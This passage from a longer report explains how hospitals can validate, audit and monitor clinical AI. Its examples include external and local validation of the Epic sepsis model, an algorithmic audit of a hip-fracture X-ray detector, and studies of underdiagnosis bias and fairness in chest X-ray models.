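| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
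| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across sites. Version 2 did better at every site, but its results still varied widely. Michigan would have found fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases at Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had more false alerts at Michigan's threshold of 14. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a larger share of alerts were correct (a higher PPV) in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

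Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections patients already have when they arrive than those they catch in hospital. At Emory and MetroHealth, most sepsis began in the emergency department, compared with 39% of cases at Michigan and 44% in Oregon. The season may also have mattered, because Michigan's data ran from November to March and Emory's covered only August and September.

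### The question and the patients

The hospital should start by writing down what the system will predict, how far ahead, and what staff will do about an alert. The time window alone can greatly change the results. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, tested version 1 on 145,885 encounters in Houston. For sepsis within six hours of an alert, sensitivity was 14.7% and PPV was 7.6%. For sepsis at any time during the hospital stay, the same alerts had a sensitivity of 41.5% and a PPV of 31.4%. But the second pair of figures includes late alerts. About half of the patients who had both an alert and sepsis got the alert only after the sepsis had begun.

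The test should then include every consecutive patient for whom the system would run, over a fixed period. Selecting patients by hand tends to leave out the confusing cases, but even a complete series can mislead if it includes many patients for whom the alert would not be used. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained version 2 of the model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and many such patients, such as those with a sprained ankle, are easy to rank below someone with sepsis. A hospital that plans to act on alerts only for admitted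 patients should expect a result closer to 0.75.

Excluding patients from a test can also make a model look better than it is. Epic advises hospitals to ignore version 2's scores during a patient's first hour if there is no result yet from a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test. Wong and colleagues followed this rule and left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count result. This removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory, 15.4% in Oregon, 20.0% at MetroHealth and 30.1% at Michigan. None of these patients could have had a usable warning, and counting them as missed lowers the model's sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%, and at MetroHealth to 48%.

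The exclusion is reasonable for judging the scores that Epic considers valid. Clinicians may also have recognised sepsis in many of these patients without help, since the study's definition of sepsis required an order for antibiotics. But a hospital needs the lower figure to know how many of its patients with sepsis will get a warning, so it should report both.

### Deciding who had sepsis

The reference standard is the method for deciding which patients truly had the condition. Sepsis has no single definitive test, so the choice of method affects the result. A researcher on the 2021 study said in the University of Michigan article *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes and was too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

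Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions of sepsis to the same patients and the same scores. Under Sepsis-3, the research definition used to train the model, 5,832 encounters involved sepsis and the AUROC was 0.89. Under a definition based on the federal government's measure of hospital quality, 2,366 did and the AUROC was 0.94. Under the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition, 3,881 did and the AUROC was 0.85. A hospital should therefore choose its definition before it sees any results, so that it can't pick the most favourable one.

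The hospital also has to check whether the model merely repeats what clinicians already suspect. Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, but a doctor who orders antibiotics has usually already thought of infection. Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Kamran and colleagues in which version 1's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers counted only scores from before treatment. Version 2 did better at Mass General Brigham, where its AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when researchers used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures. It fell to 0.75 for scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

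Automated definitions can also miss sepsis that clinicians didn't recognise, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge. Sepsis-3, as they applied it, counts only patients who had cultures and antibiotics. If nobody recognises a patient's sepsis, the patient counts as not having it and a correct alert counts as a false one, even though an alert could be most valuable for these patients.

Clinicians can find such cases by reading a sample of records. Dutta and colleagues checked their definitions against 35 randomly chosen records. If those records came from all encounters, only about one would have involved sepsis, so a hospital should add records from flagged patients and from patients who died or went to intensive care unexpectedly.

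### How many patients are enough

The number of patients with the disease largely determines how precisely a hospital can measure sensitivity. A simple estimate of the number needed is:

n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / d²

If a hospital expects a sensitivity of 60% and wants to measure it to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, it needs 369 patients with sepsis. If 2.9% of encounters involve sepsis, as at Mass General Brigham, the hospital needs about 12,700 encounters. Fuller methods for calculating sample size, such as the one Dutta and colleagues used, also cover the precision of the AUROC and calibration.

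Large hospitals can record the required 369 sepsis cases in weeks, but small ones may not. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study together had 102 cases in five and a half months. With so few cases, if the measured sensitivity were 60%, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. The two hospitals would need about 20 months to record 369 cases, and much longer to measure sensitivity separately in each age group.

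### Scoring patients or predictions

The sepsis model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so the hospital must decide whether to evaluate it per patient or per prediction. In a per-patient evaluation, the hospital checks whether a patient's score ever reached the threshold before sepsis began. In a per-prediction evaluation, it checks whether sepsis followed each score within a few hours. Per-patient results usually look much better.

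Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared the two methods on 31,951 hospital stays at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. They used the general version of the model, without local retraining. The table shows their results alongside those of Wong and colleagues. The per-prediction figures count sepsis within eight hours at Tufts and within four hours elsewhere.

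| | AUROC per patient | AUROC per prediction | PPV per patient | PPV per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.75 | 13% | 2% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 2% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.86 | 25% | 4% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.86 | 20% | 2% |
| Tufts | 0.86 | 0.62 | 14.5% | 4% |

At Tufts, there were six false alerts for every correct one by the first method and 24 by the second. Tuttle and colleagues explain why per-patient scoring is too favourable. For each patient with sepsis, they used the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began. This discards any earlier false alarms, but a nurse who sees an alert does not know when, or whether, sepsis will begin. Patients without sepsis also had shorter stays (a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis), so they had fewer chances to set off a false alarm.

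Michigan may also have had so many false alerts partly because the model scored each patient more often, which gave it more chances to be wrong. A typical patient had 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth. Specificity measured per prediction over four hours was 96% at both sites, but measured per patient it was 83% at Michigan and 96% at MetroHealth.

The AUROC fell much further at Tufts than elsewhere, probably partly because of how the researchers calculated it. They measured performance separately for each hour of the stay, starting two hours after admission, and averaged the results. Both sepsis and high scores are most common soon after patients arrive, so pooling all hours raises the AUROC somewhat because the model scores new arrivals higher than patients who have been there for days.

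Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to protect staff from overload, and this muting also needs testing. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to guessing. An early false alarm could silence a later, correct alert. Wong and colleagues also simulated an eight-hour mute, which greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

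Whether to score the system per patient or per prediction depends on how staff will respond to alerts. If the first alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, per-patient scoring is close to what happens in practice. If every alert interrupts someone, the hospital needs the per-prediction figures.

### False alerts and calibration

The workload a system creates is easier to see in numbers of patients than in percentages. The table converts the per-patient results for Michigan and MetroHealth into patient numbers. Multiplying the number of sepsis cases by the sensitivity gives the number of true alerts, and dividing that by the PPV gives the total number of alerts.

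| Per 1,000 encounters | Michigan | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|
| With sepsis | 41 | 18 |
| True alerts | 25 | 11 |
| Missed cases | 16 | 7 |
| False alerts | 165 | 43 |
| All flagged encounters | 190 | 54 |

Both sites averaged about 270 encounters a day during the study. At these rates, staff at Michigan would have had to assess about 51 flagged patients a day to find seven with sepsis, and staff at MetroHealth about 14 to find three. If each assessment took ten minutes, the work would take more than eight hours a day at Michigan and less than two and a half at MetroHealth. The workload would be higher if the same patient set off several alerts.

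Calibration matters most when clinicians read the score as a risk. Version 2's score is not a probability, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues treated the scores as probabilities, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was five percentage points, which is large for a condition that affected 2.9% of encounters. A hospital could recalibrate the scores or show staff only whether a patient is above the threshold.

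For models that predict a risk, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* recommends plotting predicted against observed risk as a smooth curve across the whole range. Its example is a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack, tested on 38,642 patients. The total number of deaths was within about 1% of the prediction, but the model overestimated the risk for patients whose predicted risk was above 20%. Comparing only the totals would have missed this, as would the common practice of plotting averages for ten groups of patients.

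### Setting the threshold

No threshold is best for every hospital. One common method gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. At Mass General Brigham, the method produced a threshold of 9. At that threshold, the system found 82.4% of sepsis cases but flagged 21.2% of all encounters, and only 11.4% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the same method produced a threshold of 18, at which the system found 69.4% of cases and flagged 35.7% of patients. Equal weighting is a poor choice for a rare condition because a small loss of specificity affects far more people than a small gain in sensitivity.

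Net benefit is a better guide because it makes the hospital state how many false alerts it would accept to find one more case. If that number is k, then:

net benefit = true alerts − false alerts / k

Using no alerts gives a net benefit of zero. If staff would accept ten false alerts for each true one, the net benefit per 1,000 encounters is 25 − 16.5 = 8.5 at Michigan and 11 − 4.3 = 6.7 at MetroHealth, so the alerts are worthwhile at both. If staff would accept only five, the net benefit falls to −8 at Michigan and 2.4 at MetroHealth. Michigan would be better off without the alerts at its threshold of 14, though a higher threshold might still be worthwhile. Dutta and colleagues drew net-benefit curves for their own hospitals and concluded that the model helped only where false alarms did little harm.

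The value of k should depend on what follows an alert. It can be high if a nurse only makes a quick check, but should be lower if the alert leads straight to antibiotics, which can have side effects and encourage resistant bacteria. After choosing a threshold, the hospital should test it on later patients, not on the ones used to choose it.

### The silent trial

A hospital can take most of these measurements from old records, but records don't show how the system will behave on live data. In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the system runs on current patients while staff cannot see its output. The trial can reveal problems before they affect anyone's care, such as results arriving late, a laboratory changing the name of a test, or the software reading the wrong field.

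A silent trial also prevents alerts from influencing the reference standard. In the study by Wong and colleagues, staff could see version 2's alerts. An alert might lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which count toward the definition of sepsis and could make the alert look correct. The effect was probably small, because the rate of sepsis did not change noticeably and the same sites had already been using alerts from version 1. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. The best time for a silent trial is therefore before a hospital first switches a system on.

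The Mass General Brigham study was a silent trial. The researchers trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023, then ran it unchanged from March to August 2024. Performance did not drift, but the trial did not cover winter, when flu and other chest infections are common.

Silent trials also suit other kinds of AI. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes one at an NHS trust, which used the results to configure its X-ray software and prepare the safety documents. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes another at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, which tested a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay. It took six months to collect 1,052 admissions, which shows how slowly evidence accumulates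 in a specialist service.

There is still no standard way to run silent trials. A review led by Adelaide University researchers found wide variation in how hospitals conduct them and what they measure, according to the university's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Hospitals should be careful when comparing their results with those of other hospitals.

A silent trial cannot show whether clinicians will respond to alerts or whether patients will benefit. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that the Epic model improved outcomes. It compared patients before and after alerts began, and found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower afterwards. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff became more aware of sepsis and recorded more mild cases, the death rate would have fallen even if the alerts saved nobody.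 A randomised trial would be more convincing, but most hospitals cannot afford to run one alone.

### Adopt, adjust or refuse

Before the silent trial ends, the hospital should set its criteria, such as the lowest acceptable sensitivity and the most alerts its staff can handle in a day. Otherwise, after months of work, people may be tempted to accept whatever result they get.

Version 1's results in Houston would justify refusing to use it. Its median warning time was zero minutes, and it found only about one case in seven within six hours of an alert. Version 2's results at Michigan are less clear-cut, because it found patients hours before they met the criteria for sepsis but gave nearly seven false alerts for every true one. Michigan could raise the alert threshold, or have a nurse screen flagged patients before anyone interrupts a doctor, as Wong and colleagues suggest.

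A hospital can also limit where it uses the model. At Mass General Brigham, the per-prediction AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where most patients are already very ill. A hospital with similar results could use the alerts only in the emergency department.

After any substantial adjustment, the hospital needs to test the system again on new patients. The decision to adopt it is also provisional, because the hospital's mix of patients can change quickly, as it did in hospitals using sepsis alerts during COVID-19.

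### Should local testing replace external validation?

In *All models are local* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues propose replacing external validation with "recurring local validation". Each hospital would test a model before using it and regularly afterwards, retraining the model when necessary. Software companies already maintain their machine-learning systems this way.

Proponents of local testing base their case partly on the models' inputs. Many models use operational data, such as which tests staff order and when, as well as biological measurements. If a model that predicts readmission worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they write, one would have to ask how that was possible, given how much patients and care differ. A test elsewhere also cannot show whether a model is useful locally, since that depends on what local staff do with its output. They point out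 that Epic moved to local retraining after criticism of version 1 of its model.

The preprint suggests that external validation "may not even be necessary". The shorter version published in *Nature Medicine*, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), omits that phrase and calls external validation insufficient, a weaker claim that few researchers would dispute.

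One objection is that small hospitals lack the data and staff for repeated testing. Youssef and colleagues reply that a hospital without historical records can collect data in silent mode, and that even a small amount can help to adapt a model. They cite a model of patient deterioration that researchers adapted to COVID-19 using data from the first few weeks of the pandemic. A few weeks of data may improve a sepsis model, but a small hospital could not use them to measure the model's accuracy precisely enough to know whether it finds 50% or 70% of cases.

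A small hospital can still quickly measure an important number, the share of patients the system flags, because counting alerts requires no diagnoses. 1,000 encounters are enough to distinguish a hospital where 5% of patients are flagged from one where 19% are, and each of the two smallest Mass General Brigham hospitals sees about that many patients in a month. To estimate sensitivity, a small hospital could pool its cases with those of similar hospitals or rely partly on their results. Youssef and colleagues doubt that similarity is a safe guide, because two hospitals can have similar patients but very different equipment and procedures. That is a good reason to run a silent trial at every hospital, but results from elsewhere still have some value.

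Another objection to local testing is that one hospital's results cannot show whether a problem is local or general. A hospital that measured an AUROC of 0.72 for version 1 might have blamed its own patients or records. Only results from many hospitals could show that such shortfalls were common, although some sites matched Epic's figures. Local tests can also miss a shortcut that works at that hospital, and a hospital cannot run a silent trial of every product on the market. *From bedside to bench*, a 2026 paper on clinical prediction research, therefore calls external validation essential for any tool meant for use beyond where it was built.

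The best reply to this objection is that published local validations can together serve as external validation. The 2021 Michigan study tested the model on one hospital's patients, but its results served as a warning to hundreds of others. The study by Wong and colleagues likewise consists of four local validations with a common method. This works only if hospitals use the same definitions and report poor results as readily as good ones.

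Local retraining complicates the comparison because it gives each hospital a slightly different model. Wong and colleagues could not say how version 2 performs without retraining, since all four sites had retrained it. The general version reached a per-patient AUROC of 0.86 at Tufts, within the range of the retrained ones, so retraining may not account for most of the improvement over version 1. But the patients were different, so the best test would be to run both versions silently at the same hospital.

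External validation helps a hospital decide which products to consider, and a local test helps it decide whether to use one. Lee, In and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, expect models for lung complications around surgery to reach patients sooner through local development and adaptation than through immediate widespread use. But only 9 of the 59 publications they reviewed reported testing a model on another institution's patients.

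*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models to medical images. The reviewers could confirm independent external validation in 24.5% of the studies, and only 1.4% reported evidence on calibration or uncertainty. A hospital that tries a model without confirmed external validation may be the first to test it on patients from outside its development data.

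## Searching for errors that average accuracy hides

A local test can show that a system misses 5% of cases without showing whether those cases have anything in common. If most of the missed cases are patients with the same bone disease, the system is dangerous for that group, but the average hides it. An algorithmic audit is a structured search for such patterns and the harm each one could do. In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) describe how to audit medical AI, adapting a method that Raji and colleagues designed for AI in general.

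Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, applied the method to a neural network that detects hip fractures on emergency patients' X-rays. They had trained it on 45,786 hip images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. Its AUROC stayed at 0.99 in the matching test by Badgeley and colleagues, so it did not seem to depend on the shortcuts that spoiled Badgeley's model.

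### Listing what could go wrong

Auditors first set the scope by writing down what the system is for and what should improve if it works. The hip-fracture detector looks for breaks at the top of the thigh bone. A positive result leads to admission under the orthopaedic team, and the hope is for faster surgery and fewer extra scans. Auditors also name any outcome so serious that it should never happen, as hospitals do with operations on the wrong limb. Finally, they record which patients the audit leaves out. This detector cannot read hips with metal implants, which made up 27% of the Adelaide hip images, so the results do not apply to those patients.

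The auditors then follow each image from the scanner to the system's output and note weaknesses already known in similar systems. They also record who acts on the output and which later step would catch a mistake. In an emergency department, doctors often begin treatment before a radiologist has reported on the X-ray, so a wrong output may affect care before a specialist sees it.

The auditors use these maps to list possible failures, following an engineering technique called failure modes and effects analysis. A failure mode is a tendency to fail under particular conditions, rather than a single error. The auditors score each one for how severe it is, how often it is likely to happen, and how easily staff would notice it in time. In the hip-fracture audit, severity ran from 1 (no injury) to 4 (could injure or kill someone), and frequency ran from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several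 times a day). The auditors left out the third score because staff could not easily have noticed most of the failures, so nearly all would have scored the same.

Auditors use the combined score to decide which failures to test first. Liu and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of safety or setting a pass mark for it. If auditors multiply the scores, as engineers usually do, a rare failure that could kill (4 × 1) ties with a harmless one that happens every day (1 × 4), so it is safer to test every failure with the top severity score, however rare. The technique also has known problems with reproducibility and completeness, so a second team might produce a different list of failures.

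### How auditors test for failures

In exploratory error analysis, a clinician reviews every case the system got wrong, alongside some it got right, and looks for what the errors have in common. The clinician also notes any error that a person would be unlikely to make, such as missing an obvious fracture. This method doesn't require a hypothesis in advance, but it can only find failures that occurred in the test data.

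In subgroup testing, auditors measure performance separately in different groups of patients. Age and sex are the easiest to check because the records already contain them. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* also recommends grouping by technical factors, such as scanner manufacturer and image quality. Hidden disease types, such as a collapsed lung without a chest drain, usually need labeling by hand. The ranking of failures helps auditors decide which labels are worth the work.

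In adversarial testing, auditors try to make the system fail, for example by altering images or collecting real cases that it is most likely to get wrong. DeGrave and colleagues, whose work Liu and colleagues cite, showed that side markers and the position of the patient's shoulders could mislead a COVID-19 detector for chest X-rays. *Toward universal representations of the living* proposes a related check for shortcuts, in which auditors train a simple classifier to identify the source hospital from a model's internal output. If the classifier succeeds, as it did with the pathology models, auditors have reason to investigate further but not proof of harm.

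### The hip-fracture detector under test

Before the audit, the detector and five radiologists, three of whom specialised in bones and joints, read the same 400 hip X-rays, half of which showed a fracture. The detector's AUROC was 0.994, and the radiologists' combined AUROC was 0.969. The detector found 95.5% of the fractures, compared with 94.5% for the best radiologist, and raised only one false alarm. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the radiologists, who had no clinical information and whose answers counted as positive only if they were certain. When uncertain answers also counted as positive, their combined AUROC rose to 0.985.

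The team then ran the detector, unchanged, on 81 hip X-rays from Stanford University Medical Center in California, 40 of them with a fracture.

| | Adelaide, threshold 0.62 | Stanford, threshold 0.62 | Stanford, threshold 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Sensitivity | 95.5% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Specificity | 99.5% | 100% | 87.8% |

The team had set the threshold of 0.62 on the development data to match the sensitivity of the best radiologist. At Stanford, the detector missed 10 of the 40 fractures at that threshold, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say would make it clinically unusable there. Lowering the threshold to 0.0001 restored the sensitivity but produced five false alarms among 41 hips without a fracture. The new threshold is also unreliable. With 40 fractures, a sensitivity above 95% means missing at most one, so the threshold depended on the score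 of a single X-ray. The team also measured its performance on the same images they had used to choose it.

The audit found a different problem, in hips with abnormal bones. In the planned subgroups, the detector had a higher AUROC than the radiologists for both sexes, all four age groups and every type of fracture except the nine subtle ones (0.964 against the radiologists' 0.982). But a radiologist who reviewed the detector's ten errors found more hips with abnormal bones than expected. The team then labelled every such hip among the 400 and found six, each with either a severely deformed joint or Paget's disease, the condition that the software in the mock radiology exams had classified as normal. The detector was wrong on three of the six. It missed two of the three fractures in these hips, and its only false alarm in the reader study was in another of them.

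The detector also missed a badly displaced fracture that a person would easily have found. Heat maps of the areas that most influenced it suggested that it relied mainly on the inner edge of the bone, which follows a smooth curve in a healthy hip. It may have missed the fracture because the broken pieces happened to form a similar curve. The researchers caution that a single error cannot establish this, and that heat maps are themselves unreliable.

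### Why a high AUROC did not rule out these errors

The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank cases, so it can stay high when every score falls. If a different scanner reduced all the detector's scores to a tenth of their value, the AUROC would not change, but no fracture's score could reach the threshold of 0.62.

In an earlier version of the paper, included in Oakden-Rayner's thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021), the researchers wrote that they had no reasonable explanation for the loss of sensitivity. They expected a model that keeps its AUROC to keep a fairly stable sensitivity too, but the example shows that sensitivity can fall even when AUROC holds. The main unanswered question is why fractures scored lower at Stanford.

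The errors on hips with abnormal bones had little effect on the averages because there were only six such hips. If the detector had been wrong on all six, its overall error rate would have risen only from 2.5% to 3.25%.

The two problems need different remedies. A hospital can address the first by using data from its own patients to set the threshold. The developer could address the second by retraining the detector on more X-rays of abnormal bones or by excluding deformed hips from the intended use, although Liu and colleagues note that excluding a group could leave it with worse care than everyone else. A hospital can't retrain the detector, but it can have a radiologist check these patients' X-rays promptly. To do this, staff must recognise the patients before the detector runs, which may be difficult because some people with Paget's disease don't know they have it.

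### How little a clean result proves

With three errors in six cases, the true error rate in such hips could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%. The auditors also chose the group after seeing the errors, which tends to exaggerate the rate. But the finding justifies a closer look. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues defend small subgroups on the grounds that an audit is meant to discover possible failures, and Liu and colleagues would want any finding confirmed in a larger sample.

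Ruling out a failure takes far more cases than discovering one. If a system fails in a share p of some group, the chance that it gets n cases right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Cases tested, all correct | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
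| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

An auditor who tests 20 patients with Paget's disease and finds no errors cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, that the system fails in one such patient in seven. Lowering this upper limit on the failure rate to 1% takes about 300 cases without an error. For all but the smallest samples, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of error-free cases.

One hospital may never see 300 fractures in abnormal hips. Only three of the 200 fractures in the reader study were of this kind, and at that rate, finding 300 would take about 20,000 fractures. The Adelaide team collected images from eleven years of X-rays, and only about 5,500 of them showed a fracture. Auditors can find more cases by searching medical records for patients with the disease, or by pooling cases with other hospitals.

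Testing many groups raises the risk of a false alarm about a group that is fine. If auditors test 20 unrelated groups at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look different by luck. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) recommends that auditors report their statistical power (their chance of detecting a real difference) and how they corrected for the number of comparisons.

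### Which patients the system wrongly calls healthy

The hip-fracture team had no data on patients' race or ethnicity, so they could not check for differences between those groups. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used such data for a large collection of chest X-rays from Boston. The researchers trained networks on this and two other public collections and measured the underdiagnosis rate, the share of ill patients whom a network labelled as having no disease. In the Boston data, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups.

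The groups with more underdiagnosis had fewer false alarms. The networks therefore classified these patients as healthy too often, rather than just being less accurate for them. A network could produce this pattern if it learned that young people are rarely ill and gave them lower scores than their X-rays justify.

The choice of error measure can change which group a system appears to serve worse. Suppose 100 of 1,000 young patients are ill and a system misses 30 of them, while 600 of 1,000 older patients are ill and it misses 90. The system misses 30% of ill young patients but only 15% of ill older ones. Yet if it correctly clears most healthy patients in both groups, a "healthy" result is more likely to be right for a young patient, because so few young patients are ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this kind of reversal for both age and sex. For triage, the share of ill patients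 missed is more useful, because missed patients would wait longer for care.

The diagnoses themselves may be biased. Software extracted them from radiologists' reports, and nobody had checked whether it worked equally well for every group. Doctors also underdiagnose some of these groups, so the reports may contain the same errors. The pattern also didn't hold in the collection from the National Institutes of Health, whose hospital admits only people with illnesses its researchers are studying. There, men and patients over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates, though the sample of patients over 80 was very small.

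Newer kinds of model have similar gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that when one such model was tested on the Boston X-rays, its underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points.

### Fairness corrections at the next hospital

A developer who finds such a gap can try to remove it during training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays. They trained some with methods that give more weight to neglected groups, or that strip information about age, sex and race from a model's internal output. These methods worked well on other patients from the same collection. In standard models for detecting enlarged hearts, the share of missed cases differed by 20 percentage points between patients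 aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The best corrected models closed that gap with about the same AUROC.

The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were usually more accurate elsewhere too, but fairness was much less predictable. The researchers compared models across 16 combinations of a finding and a demographic characteristic. In five of these, models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more, the two were only weakly related. In the other eight, models with smaller gaps in Boston also tended to have smaller gaps elsewhere.

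A correction can fail to carry over because a move to a new hospital may harm one group more than another:

gap at the new hospital = gap at the old hospital + (increase in errors for group A − increase in errors for group B)

A model trained on Stanford X-rays had almost equal underdiagnosis rates for men and women at Stanford. On Boston X-rays, the rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men. A Boston hospital could not have predicted the resulting gap of about three points from the Stanford result.

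Yang and colleagues also looked for a better way to choose a model when no data from the new hospital are available. Choosing models whose internal output contained the least demographic information led to smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than choosing those with the smallest gap in Boston. This could help developers, but it doesn't guarantee smaller gaps, and it would be a mistake where age or sex really does affect the disease. A smaller gap on one measure can also come with a larger gap on another. Among models that decide whether an X-ray shows any disease, those with more equal underdiagnosis had less equal calibration. Like any other validation result, a maker's evidence of fairness is a finding about the patients tested, so a hospital should measure the gaps again in its own patients.

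### Failures that nobody imagined

The hip-fracture audit is a partial answer to the objection that auditors find only the failures they can imagine. Abnormal bones were not among the planned subgroups, and the radiologist noticed them only by looking at the errors. But that depended on the sample including six such hips and on someone being able to recognise them. A condition that affects one patient in 1,000 would be absent from about two thirds of random samples of 400 patients.

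An audit can also find no errors because the auditors looked in the wrong place. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested an audit program on synthetic patients, for whom the researchers knew the cause of every gap between groups. The part of the program meant to identify the cause was right in all 144 test cases when the researchers had told it which features to examine. When they gave it the wrong features, it failed in all 48 cases where the model was the cause, and gave no warning.

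Software can find groups that no auditor thought of. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect enlarged hearts and used a clustering program to sort 22,281 test X-rays into 15 groups of similar cases. The model's sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across these groups, compared with 39% to 60% across groups defined by recorded facts such as age, sex, race and other illnesses. In one group with many heavier men, the model found only about 10% of the enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall.

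The contrast is less impressive than it looks because the clustering program used the model's own predictions to form the groups. One group consisted mostly of patients the model had classified as positive, so a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2% were almost inevitable. That group was also the only one whose AUROC differed significantly from that of the other patients.

Some of the groups are still worth investigating. Two of them contained many patients with tubes or other medical devices, but the model found 39% of enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. Nothing in the records explained the difference, even though this collection has more than 80 kinds of label. The software can find a group of X-rays, but a radiologist has to work out what they have in common.

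### Who should audit, and with what access

Liu and colleagues don't specify who should carry out audits, but they want developers and users to share the work. Developers know the system and can change it, but they have a commercial reason to stop looking early. Hospitals know their patients and see what happens after an error, but few have staff with both the clinical and the technical skills. The Adelaide researchers audited their own model and published unflattering results, so self-audit can be honest, but they had no product to sell and therefore less to lose than a company would.

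The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists has recommended that imaging departments appoint a radiologist with the skills to audit their AI systems regularly. According to the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems*, the college was also adding audits to its practice standards.

Auditors can do most of their work without a company's trade secrets. Running new cases through the system is nearly as useful as having the model's code, which companies rarely share. The training data are a low priority because the system's errors on them often have little to do with its errors in use. A detailed description of the patients in them is usually enough. Auditors do need test cases with reliable diagnoses, the system's output for each case, and labels such as age, ethnicity and scanner. A hospital should secure the right to run its own test cases before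 it signs a contract, while it still has bargaining power.

Some conditions are too rare for any one hospital to test. A professional college or national health service could assemble shared collections, such as 300 hip X-rays from patients with Paget's disease, and run every developer's product on them. It would have to keep the images private, because a developer who trained on them could pass the test without fixing the problem.

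## Monitoring performance after deployment

A local test and an audit measure how well a system worked on the patients a hospital had at the time. The patients, the equipment and the staff's habits later change, and the maker may update the software. Monitoring means measuring the system's performance repeatedly while clinicians use it, so that the hospital notices a decline before it harms many people.

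Many hospitals do little to monitor their AI after deployment. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of American hospitals monitored their AI after implementation in 2024, and most of those had no continuous check for change. Hospitals cannot rely on the makers to do the monitoring either. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

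### What a hospital can watch

| Signal | When it is available | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
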